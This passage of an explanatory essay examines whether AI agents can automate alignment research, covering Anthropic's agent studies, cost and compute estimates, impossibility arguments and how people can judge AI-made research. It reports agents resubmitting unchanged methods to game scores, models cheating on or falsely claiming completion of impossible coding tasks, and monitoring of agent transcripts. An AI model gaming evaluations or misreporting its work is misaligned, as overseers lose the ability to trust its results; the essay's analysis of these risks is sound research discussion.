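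On deception, people and agents both proposed training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version added pairs of exercises that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. It closed 82% of the gap, while no human idea closed more than 68%. The agents mostly refined the shared idea, as one would expect from a researcher who can try again.

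Most of the agents' other methods also started from published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were variations on one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used another. This works well for failures that people have studied for years, but there is less reason to expect it to work for a failure that nobody has written about.

Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that started without one. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions made a large difference. The results may differ because the August agents had a survey of the literature and the human ideas were much more specific than the April directions. In a separate trial on jailbreaks, the team gave five agents five different human ideas, and all five agents converged on similar approaches within about 20 methods.

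A monitoring model also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and flagged 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported as its best.

### An agent that worked on a stronger model

In both studies so far, capable agents were improving much weaker models. Bootstrapping instead requires each generation to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a standard index (158 against 156). The early version had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic normally applies.

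Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early model's behaviour and a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

The 65% is the most striking number in the study and also one of the easiest to over-read. It is the best of Sonnet 5's attempts, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that same audit. The audit covered ten known failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. The team also did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial models later undergo. And a difference of two points on the index is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.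 Still, a model brought a slightly stronger one most of the way to a commercial standard on the measured behaviours, which is what the first small step of bootstrapping would look like.

### Two versions of the same paper

The researchers narrowed their claims in the second version of their paper. The first title said that automated researchers "can reliably mitigate alignment failures". The second drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The first abstract said the methods improved safety "while preserving general capability". The second says they "largely" preserve it, which fits better with the drop in instruction-following that both versions report in an appendix. The second abstract also specifies that the human researchers submitted "one-shot" methods.

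A smaller change concerns how fixes are judged. In the first version, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determined whether a fix had worked. The later version refers to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance. People still choose them, and AI models grade many of the answers.

Both versions have the same main results, and their abstracts end with the same sentence, which concludes only that automating work on well-characterised failures "may be practical in the near term". The later title fairly describes what the experiments found.

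### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the part of the premise that the Anthropic studies had left out. Agents tried to answer the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One or more of each paper's original authors then graded the agents' work as a conference reviewer would.

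One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was close to alignment research. It was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data, which is a more general machine learning problem.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August study. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate allowance for experiments. The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

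The agents had no trouble with the practical work. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The agents didn't get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to. The reviewers were impressed by the literature surveys and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

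Both agents stopped exploring early when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. Instead of using its remaining 110 hours to try something new, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

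AI reviewers gave the agents feedback on their drafts many times. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the criticism called for a better experiment or a fresh start. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

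### How far to trust the negative result

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harder on an approach that differed from their own. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The researchers have published the reviews so that others can check them.

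The original authors had spent months on their papers. Nobody asked a person to answer the same questions in six days, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have done better in that time. But lack of time is a weak explanation for the agents' failure, because they gave up on their best ideas early and left much of their budget unused.

The software around the model might also have held it back, so the team gave the question about tabular data to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset to work with. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again its experiments were too small and its paper contributed nothing new. The team plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The failure is evidence about the models of mid-2026,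 and better models may overcome it.

The contrast with the August study is still informative, because the same model did well in one and badly in the other. One difference is that the August benchmarks gave a fairly dependable score, so an agent could drop an idea after half an hour, expecting to try many more. Without such a score, an agent that drops ideas quickly may be rejecting good ones after an inconclusive test. Trying many ideas can make up for poor judgement only when sorting the good from the bad takes little effort.

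The experiments also differed in ways other than the score. The August agents worked in teams, used software designed for their task, and only had to improve on an existing model, while the agents in the other experiment had to produce something new enough for a leading conference. No study has yet tested the same agents on the same alignment problem with and without a score, which would show how much of the difference in results comes from the score.

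### What developers can buy so far

Developers can now use AI agents to search for better training methods, provided that people have already identified the failure, found a way to measure it, and made each test quick and cheap. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, since agents cost $22 an hour in April and running the model cost about $4 an hour in August, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Agents can also do much of the engineering and reading that open-ended research involves, even where they can't yet do the research itself.

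People chose the problems, wrote the rules and decided what would count as success. In August, they read roughly 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. Anthropic says that the problem it picked for the April study was "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are not as neat.

The first premise therefore has good support for research that a computer can score, but very little for research that depends on judgement. Anthropic hopes to get from the first kind to the second through weak-to-strong supervision, but this requires finding a method that transfers widely, and the one trial on a commercial model showed no improvement.

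Agents may also be unable to do some important alignment work because the tests are slow or don't exist. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only after a model has been working by itself for days. An agent that gets a result every half hour can try hundreds of ideas in about a week, but only two or three if each result takes three days.

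## How much research compute buys, and how much the problem needs

Suppose agents could do every kind of alignment research. Developers would still have to afford enough of it, which is the plan's second premise. We can write the cost as a bill:

bill = (price of a researcher-hour × number of hours) + experiment compute + human review

Researchers can now roughly measure the price of an hour of automated research, at least for some kinds of work. Nobody has a defensible figure for how many hours solving alignment would take. Experiments and human review also cost money, but they matter mostly because they limit how quickly a developer can turn money into research.

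### How much work one set of chips could do

In 2023, Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of how much alignment research a cautious group of AI developers could do for each month of its lead over rivals. He imagined that the group would stop making its AI more capable when going further would be too dangerous, and would then use all its chips for alignment research.

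Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Finnveden took a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. The same chips could afterwards run enough copies of the model to write about 20 million tokens a second (23 million before rounding). He then turned tokens into researchers:

1. Assume that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work.
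2. Assume that ten copies can share that work, so each writes only 10 of the 100 tokens.
3. At 50 tokens a second, the ten copies finish in a fifth of a second. Together they act as one researcher who works five times as fast as a person.
4. The copies work 24 hours a day and a person works eight, which triples the advantage. Each team of ten does 15 months of human work in a month.

Finnveden concluded that each month of lead was worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, but that number of researchers looks too low. A team of ten copies writes 10 × 50 = 500 tokens a second, and 23 million divided by 500 is 46,000. He seems to have undercounted by a factor of three because he divided a total that assumed 24-hour days by 15 months of eight-hour days. With eight-hour days throughout, a month of lead is worth 46,000 researchers working for 15 months, or about 166 million researcher-hours.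 At that rate, the hypothetical project that needed 100 million hours would take 18 days.

The inputs matter much more than this correction. Finnveden wrote that he "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens for a second of research. The speed of 50 tokens a second was also a guess, and the split into ten streams was an assumption. If a second of research took 10,000 tokens instead, the month would yield only 1.7 million hours.

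The estimate could also be too low. Finnveden considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute in four months instead of twelve. Developers usually spend extra compute on both a larger model and more training text, so each would grow about 32-fold. The chips would process about 32 times as much text in a third of the time, so they could run roughly 100 times as many copies once training ended.

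He acknowledged that the calculation was incomplete. He doubted that a fixed number of tokens could be treated as equivalent to a researcher, because AI systems will be good at different things from people. He also pointed out that developers need to be confident that the work is safe, which is harder than making it safe.

### What an hour cost in 2026

Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers replaced some of this guesswork with cost figures. The April figure of $22 an agent-hour includes the experiments' training runs. The August figures from Chen and colleagues, about $4 for an agent and $150 for a person, exclude experiments, so the ratio of about 37 to 1 compares only labor costs.

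An agent may also do more or less in an hour than a researcher does. If an agent needs five hours to do what a person does in one, an hour's worth of a researcher's work costs $20 instead of $4. On problems with a score, agents seem to achieve more for the money than people do. Five agents working for 48 hours on one alignment failure would cost $960 at the August rate, about as much as six and a half hours of a human researcher's time, and the agents found better methods than any of the people did. For open-ended research, the cost of matching an hour of a researcher's work is still unknown. The Princeton-led experiment allowed each agent $3,000 for running the model, and no agent wrote a paper that the reviewers would accept.

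Anthropic already runs agents on roughly the scale that Finnveden imagined. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. In a 30-day month, 30,000 agents work 21.6 million hours, which would cost $86 million at $4 an hour or $475 million at $22.

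Most of that work has nothing to do with alignment. According to Mint, Anthropic gave safety work about 12% of the compute it used for AI-driven research in a sample week in July. If the same share of the 30,000 agents worked on safety, those 3,600 agents would take a little over three years to complete 100 million hours.

### The work that only people can do

Finnveden worried that human supervisors would hold the agents back, because there are few of them and they think slowly. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of bottleneck. If people must still do a share h of the work at their old speed, and agents do the rest s times faster, then:

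speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a project would take a team of people ten months, and only people can do 10% of the work. If agents do the rest 15 times faster, that part shrinks from nine months to 18 days. The human part still takes a month, so the whole project is about six times faster. With infinitely fast agents it would be ten times faster, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, where h is the share of the work that only people can do.

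Human work can also make up most of the cost. If people do 10% of a 100-million-hour project, their 10 million hours cost $1.5 billion at $150 an hour. The agents do the other 90 million hours for $360 million at $4 an hour, so human work accounts for about four-fifths of the total. The project would also need 5,000 people for a year, or 500 for ten years. Wen and colleagues want automated researchers to relieve a shortage of human ones, but on these figures there would instead be a shortage of human reviewers.

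The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at the company. According to Mint, one system that monitors Anthropic's agents for dangerous behaviour flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see around 50 of them. Reviewing research properly would take longer than reading a transcript for signs of trouble.

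Agents can take over some of the checking, which lowers h. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. People therefore no longer need to spend much time rerunning such experiments, but they still have to decide what the results mean.

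*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this change in an economic model. With each 1% improvement in AI technology, AI does more research with the same compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by some percentage. In the formula above, the first effect (efficiency) raises s and the second (capability) lowers h. The speed-up can't exceed 1/h however cheap and fast the agents become, but more capable agents raise that limit. If h falls from 10% to 5%, the greatest possible speed-up doubles from 10 to 20.

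No one knows how fast h would fall in alignment research. If the last task left to people is judging whether evidence from weak models applies to strong ones, h may stay at a few percent for a long time.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Agents also need chips for their experiments. If developers run many more agents without adding chips for experiments, the agents may have to queue. But a clever researcher can design one experiment that replaces ten, or predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. Economists disagree about how far such skill can substitute for chips in AI research.

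They measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, each needs the other, and piling up labour alone soon stops helping. The table uses a standard economic formula, which gives labour and compute equal weight, to work out what happens to research output when labour grows and experiment compute stays the same:

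| Increase in labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | just under 2 times |

In the right-hand column, no amount of labour will ever do more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute compute for labour. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

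But the models also grew, so an experiment on a leading model needs more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run instead of its raw compute. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet the laboratories had not replaced them with people. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

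Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, and some of the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may define research and training compute differently. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute they use, which makes it hard to settle whether experiments are a bottleneck.

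In the 2026 paper, Whitfill, Wu and their co-authors call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They recommend measuring directly how much research improves when AI becomes more capable, without first settling how labour and compute combine. They also cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the limit on experiment compute rises over time. Agents that need more compute than is available one year might be able to use the added capacity the next.

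Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and puts the figure from an AI Futures Project forecasting model at around eight. It also quotes Anthropic's view that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what the company observes, which would be about fortyfold if employees are now four times as productive. The post considers this view far too pessimistic.

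Some second-hand evidence suggests that labour counts for more than Anthropic thought. The website Globaia reports on an inquiry that METR, an independent evaluator, conducted inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly through help for human researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If that is right, better labour has already sped up AI research considerably.

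All of this concerns research that makes AI more capable. Alignment research may need more or less experiment compute, depending on the question. A mathematician working on a theory of how models generalise needs hardly any. The August agents needed half an hour on one chip for each test. But to find out whether a training method still works on a leading commercial model, researchers have to train one, or at least a model of similar size.

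Small experiments save compute if their results carry over to large models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if an experiment at a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the chips needed for one full-sized experiment can run a thousand small ones. The April method worked on a small model but failed on Claude Sonnet 4, which is a reason not to assume savings that large. Agents that learned to predict which results would carry over would be more useful than agents that only ran small experiments faster.

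### Nobody has counted the hours

There is no known method for solving alignment, so nobody can list the remaining tasks and add up the hours. The hours researchers have already spent are only a minimum for the total, since the problem is still unsolved. The table below therefore covers a wide range of possible totals. It assumes that an agent-hour is worth a researcher-hour and that 30,000 agents work only on alignment.

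| Hours needed | Cost at $4 | Cost at $22 | Time for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $4 million | $22 million | 33 hours |
| 100 million | $400 million | $2.2 billion | 4.6 months |
| 10 billion | $40 billion | $220 billion | 38 years |
| 1 trillion | $4 trillion | $22 trillion | 3,800 years |

The bill differs by a factor of five or six between the two prices and by a factor of a million across the rows, so measuring the cost of agents more accurately won't help us much in judging whether developers can afford a solution.

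In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work, such as testing and improving methods for overseeing AI, studying how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and looking for ways to detect and prevent scheming. This is a reason to think that spending on compute would buy valuable research, but it doesn't establish how close that research would bring developers to a solution.

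### Research that has to be done in order

Two projects that need the same number of hours of work can take very different amounts of time to finish. A million agents can run a million separate tests at once, but extra agents don't speed up a project in which each step depends on the result of the last.

Finnveden's figures can be rearranged to show the difference between having more researchers and having faster ones. If one copy of the model had to write all 100 tokens for each second of research, instead of sharing them with nine others, the chips could run 460,000 AI researchers, each doing a month and a half of human work per month. They would produce the same 166 million hours as 46,000 researchers working ten times as fast. The two workforces would be equally useful for separate tests, but not for a line of theory that would take one person 20 years because each idea builds on the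 one before. The faster workforce could finish it in 16 months, while the slower one would need more than 13 years, however many copies joined in.

Whitfill and Wu allow for a milder version of this problem. In their model, progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives only ten times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results.

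Some results take time to observe, however fast an AI thinks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one of Anthropic's own examples, that even a self-improving AI cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. Similarly, an alignment team that wants to know how a model behaves after a month of independent work may have to let it work for a month.

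Nobody knows how much of the alignment problem is like this. The August study involved both parallel and sequential work. Its five agents ran at the same time, but each built on earlier results through about 30 rounds on a typical failure. Running 150 agents for one round each could have produced the same number of methods in far less time, but none of those agents could have learned from the others' results.

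Bootstrapping also has to happen in sequence. Extra chips can shorten the research within a round, but the second round can't start until the first has produced a model that developers are willing to trust. If each round takes at least three months of training and testing, ten rounds take at least two and a half years.

### Whether many attempts can replace good judgement

The number of hours needed also depends on how well the agents choose what to try. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts might compensate for weak research taste, but this works only if failed attempts use little compute.

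At current prices, an agent can be quite bad at choosing ideas and still cost less than a person. If it needs 30 times as many hours to come up with a good idea, it would cost $120 for every $150 spent on the person. The cost of testing the ideas can reverse this. Running many tests can make up for poor choices when tests are cheap, which is also when choosing well matters least. Suppose one in ten of a person's ideas works, compared with one in a thousand of an agent's. If a test costs $10, the agent will typically spend $10,000 on tests before it succeeds and the person $100, a difference a developer could accept. If a test means training a large model for $1 million, the agent's search costs $1 billion and the person's $10 million.

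The argument also assumes that the ideas are different enough. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, but that chance may fall to zero if all the attempts rely on the same mistaken assumption.

The evidence on this is mixed. Different starting points helped the agents in April, but in August Chen and colleagues tracked how varied the agents' ideas were and found no link with performance. Variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. The August agents were mostly refining published approaches, so the similarity of their ideas may have done little harm.

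Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could lead to a burst of progress that then stalls. They expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to verify. If a system also depends on parts that AI does not improve, those parts soon limit the whole system. Suppose two necessary processes each take an hour, and agents make one of them a hundred times faster. The total falls from 120 minutes to just over 60, and further work on the faster process saves only seconds. Alignment research could go the same way if agents quickly exhaust the problems that have scores.

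### The argument that no amount is enough

Some researchers think that looking for the right number of hours is a mistake, because the alignment problem has no solution. In a November paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values do not provide a single, stable target, that nobody can guarantee a complex AI system will meet a target across open-ended conditions, and that aligned systems could still harm society. It is a position paper that brings together other people's theorems and experiments but doesn't prove a new theorem.

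The theorems are mostly about checking. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal on deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For simple neural networks, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited. An earlier result on monitoring, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that for sufficiently powerful systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

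A result by Alan Turing explains why such limits exist. He proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI system could run some program and do something harmful if that program ever stops. A program that could always determine whether such a system was harmful could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

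These theorems rule out a universal test, but they leave open whether a particular system can be safe, or be proved safe. No method can decide whether every possible program will stop, but programmers often prove that particular programs do. Developers likewise need to build only one AI system that they have good reason to trust, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Großmann accepts that the results describe the worst case and that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

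Großmann replies that superintelligence will not be used under restricted conditions. One proposal, called Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a definition of safety and a program that verifies whether the AI meets that definition. Großmann objects that the guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world. He also argues that a system that seems good enough may not be at scale, because one that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion.

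That objection is serious when a single failure could be catastrophic, but research might still reduce the failure rate to an acceptable level. Großmann also sets a higher standard for alignment than the usual definition does. Under Christiano's distinction between misalignment and mistakes, a system can be trying to do what its users intend and still cause harm by accident. A proof that nobody can foresee all harm therefore doesn't settle whether researchers can build a system that isn't trying to cause any.

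Großmann's evidence suggests that alignment could take more research than the plan's supporters expect. He cites experiments in which groups of agents behaved worse than the same models did individually. In one of them, multi-agent organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. If those findings hold up, a method that aligns a single system will not be enough, and developers will have to study groups of systems as well.

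He also argues that the target of alignment keeps changing, partly because AI systems change what people want. This would make alignment an ongoing expense, much like computer security. Developers could still afford it if agents became more productive as fast as the work grew. But if each generation of AI needed ten times as many hours of alignment work as the last, and its agents did only twice as much work for the same money, the cost would rise fivefold per generation and be 125 times as high after three.

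## Whether people can tell good automated alignment research from bad

A developer that can afford enough research still has to decide whether the results are right. The plan's third premise is that people can tell good results from bad, with AI help if necessary. Leike was hopeful about this in 2022 because he thought evaluating research is often easier than producing it.

Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 work in a minute. In a footnote to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that this check is reliable even if a superintelligence supplies the numbers. He is less sure about checking a solar cell. The usual tests are good enough for an ordinary company's product, but a superintelligence might be able to build a cell that passed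 them all and still didn't work as intended.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, meaning that experts reliably agree on whether someone has done them correctly. Reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Bowkis and colleagues take this distinction from Leike and treat it as a spectrum.

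Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact rules for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. If 100 reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of misjudging a paper, the majority will very probably be right, but adding reviewers doesn't help when they all misjudge it because of the same false belief.

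Whole fields have made errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

In the main text of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

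| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a model trained on insecure code misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out an overall strategy for building superintelligence safely |

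Carlsmith calls research conceptual if nobody can test or prove it by the time they need to evaluate it. Relativity required a huge conceptual leap, but physicists could test its predictions, so he counts it as normal science. He thinks people are fairly good at judging normal science, which includes a lot of alignment research. He is much less confident that they can judge conceptual research, because people still disagree about old questions in philosophy and politics.

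### Why capabilities researchers get better feedback

Capabilities researchers can usually measure something close to what they want, while alignment researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. A proxy can give precise, repeatable results while measuring the wrong thing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology. They had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to an unstated assumption that led one group to measure something other than reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that biologists could probably test this explanation once someone had suggested it. An alignment team that suspects its honesty test doesn't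 measure honesty may have no safe way to find out.

Trusting a bad result is also more dangerous in alignment research than in capabilities research. A capabilities team may lose a training run and can try again, but a bad alignment result may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues say this is why alignment can't depend on repeated trial and error, which has corrected many mistakes in physics. They point out that trial and error works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

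Another commenter argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Its success eventually shows up in objective measures, such as revenue from AI or the world's production of chips and electricity, while success in alignment has to be judged by people, who may be wrong. If the commenter is right, working harder on automated alignment research can't remove the difference. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible, and that it was one reason to have norms and laws that hold capabilities research back.

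His essay offers some reasons for optimism. Companies want AI to design products and cure diseases, and this work is also hard to evaluate, so they will spend heavily on better ways to check it. Some of those methods should carry over to alignment. Alignment researchers also have unusually good access to what they study, since they can inspect and alter a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed. But a company might automate AI research long before it automates biology, so these methods could arrive when little time is left and the models are much more dangerous.

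### The judgements behind a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues reach their warning about hidden errors in four steps, none of which requires a scheming agent:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment (OSA) of the next model that is calibrated and shows a low risk.
2. Producing an OSA requires judgements on which people make systematic errors.
3. Errors in AI-generated research are harder to catch than errors in human research.
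4. Developers can't count on finding the errors by trial and error, because an error may come to light only after they have deployed a misaligned model.

An OSA is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things go wrong. If a developer assessed 100 models as each having a 1% risk of being misaligned, about one of them should turn out to be misaligned. If the next model will also do alignment research, the OSA must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model's successor. A harmless model might still produce research that nobody can evaluate, and then there would be no reliable assessment of its successor.

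In the early rounds, people make most of the important judgements. They decide whether the experiments cover enough situations, whether the results apply outside the laboratory, and whether agents have improved alignment or only the scores. But agents make many small choices that affect those judgements. For instance, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model decides which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

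Later, agents may invent the measures and write the OSAs, using concepts increasingly unfamiliar to people. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body reviewing work it has funded. If an agent's measure were flawed, the results of every study that relied on it could be misleading.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers can't spot. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers can spot 80 of them. The developer trains the agent on the reviewers' objections until those 80 disappear. The reports are now much better, but reviewers can't see the remaining 20 errors, so they may conclude that the agent has stopped making mistakes. Further training could make the reports worse by rewarding new errors that look convincing.

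Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. An agent building a scheming test might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knew to look would catch this, but Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a test could leak information in ways that no human reviewer would think to check.

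Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and pressure to review it quickly makes errors easier to miss. A method for aligning superintelligence might also depend on arguments that no human can follow, however much time they have.

Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks leave a model no honest way to succeed, so these figures are weak evidence of how models behave on ordinary work. The developers caught the behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of open-ended research often won't know whether a task was possible.

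In an online discussion about handing alignment research to AI, Dai distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries but makes innocent mistakes. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks. Innocent mistakes on hard alignment problems may be more dangerous, because the solutions could look good to both people and the AI. A developer that had trained its agents to be diligent and honest might then trust them with problems they couldn't solve.

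### Whether human experts are good enough judges

Human researchers could solve alignment by themselves only if they could recognise a solution. Carlsmith thinks this doesn't establish that they could recognise one from an AI of similar ability, because people who evaluate a colleague's work also know something about the colleague.

Carlsmith compares evaluating alignment research to a detective checking an alibi. Bob gives a detailed and consistent account of where he was on the night of a murder, and the detective believes him partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. A superintelligence could, so the same account from it would be much weaker evidence. Carlsmith calls judging the story itself "output-focused" evaluation and judging its source "process-focused" evaluation. People usually combine the two, but they know less about how an AI produces its work than about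 how a colleague does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, doubts that people are good at judging even each other's claims. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* quotes him as saying that people in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Since they couldn't decide between two honest humans, Yudkowsky doubts they could verify the work of alien minds that may be lying.

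Carlsmith grants that the disagreement is worrying, but notes that the debate about alignment is young. Much of the debate has been conceptual, so the disagreement is weaker evidence about research that people can test. Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers can see and verify the results.

Carlsmith also asks less of reviewers than Yudkowsky does. He wants AIs that aren't scheming to do research as well as the best human experts do. Reviewers would not have to judge work far beyond their own abilities until later, when they would have those AIs to help them.

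### Ten reassuring papers

Even if every paper is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 50% chance that its next model is misaligned. Its agents then produce ten papers, all reassuring. Each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned.

If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of misalignment. The odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 1,024 after ten papers:

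risk = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory about how AI agents behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the model was safe. For simplicity, assume that a safe model always gets a reassuring result. If the theory is true, a misaligned model gets a reassuring result half the time.

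- If the model is safe, the chance of ten reassuring papers is 100%.
- If it is misaligned, the chance is 10% + (90% × 1/1,024), or about 10.1%.

risk = 10.1 ÷ (10.1 + 100) ≈ 9%

The real risk is more than 90 times the first estimate, although nobody has misreported an experiment. The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same situation, in which ten papers share an unrecognised assumption.

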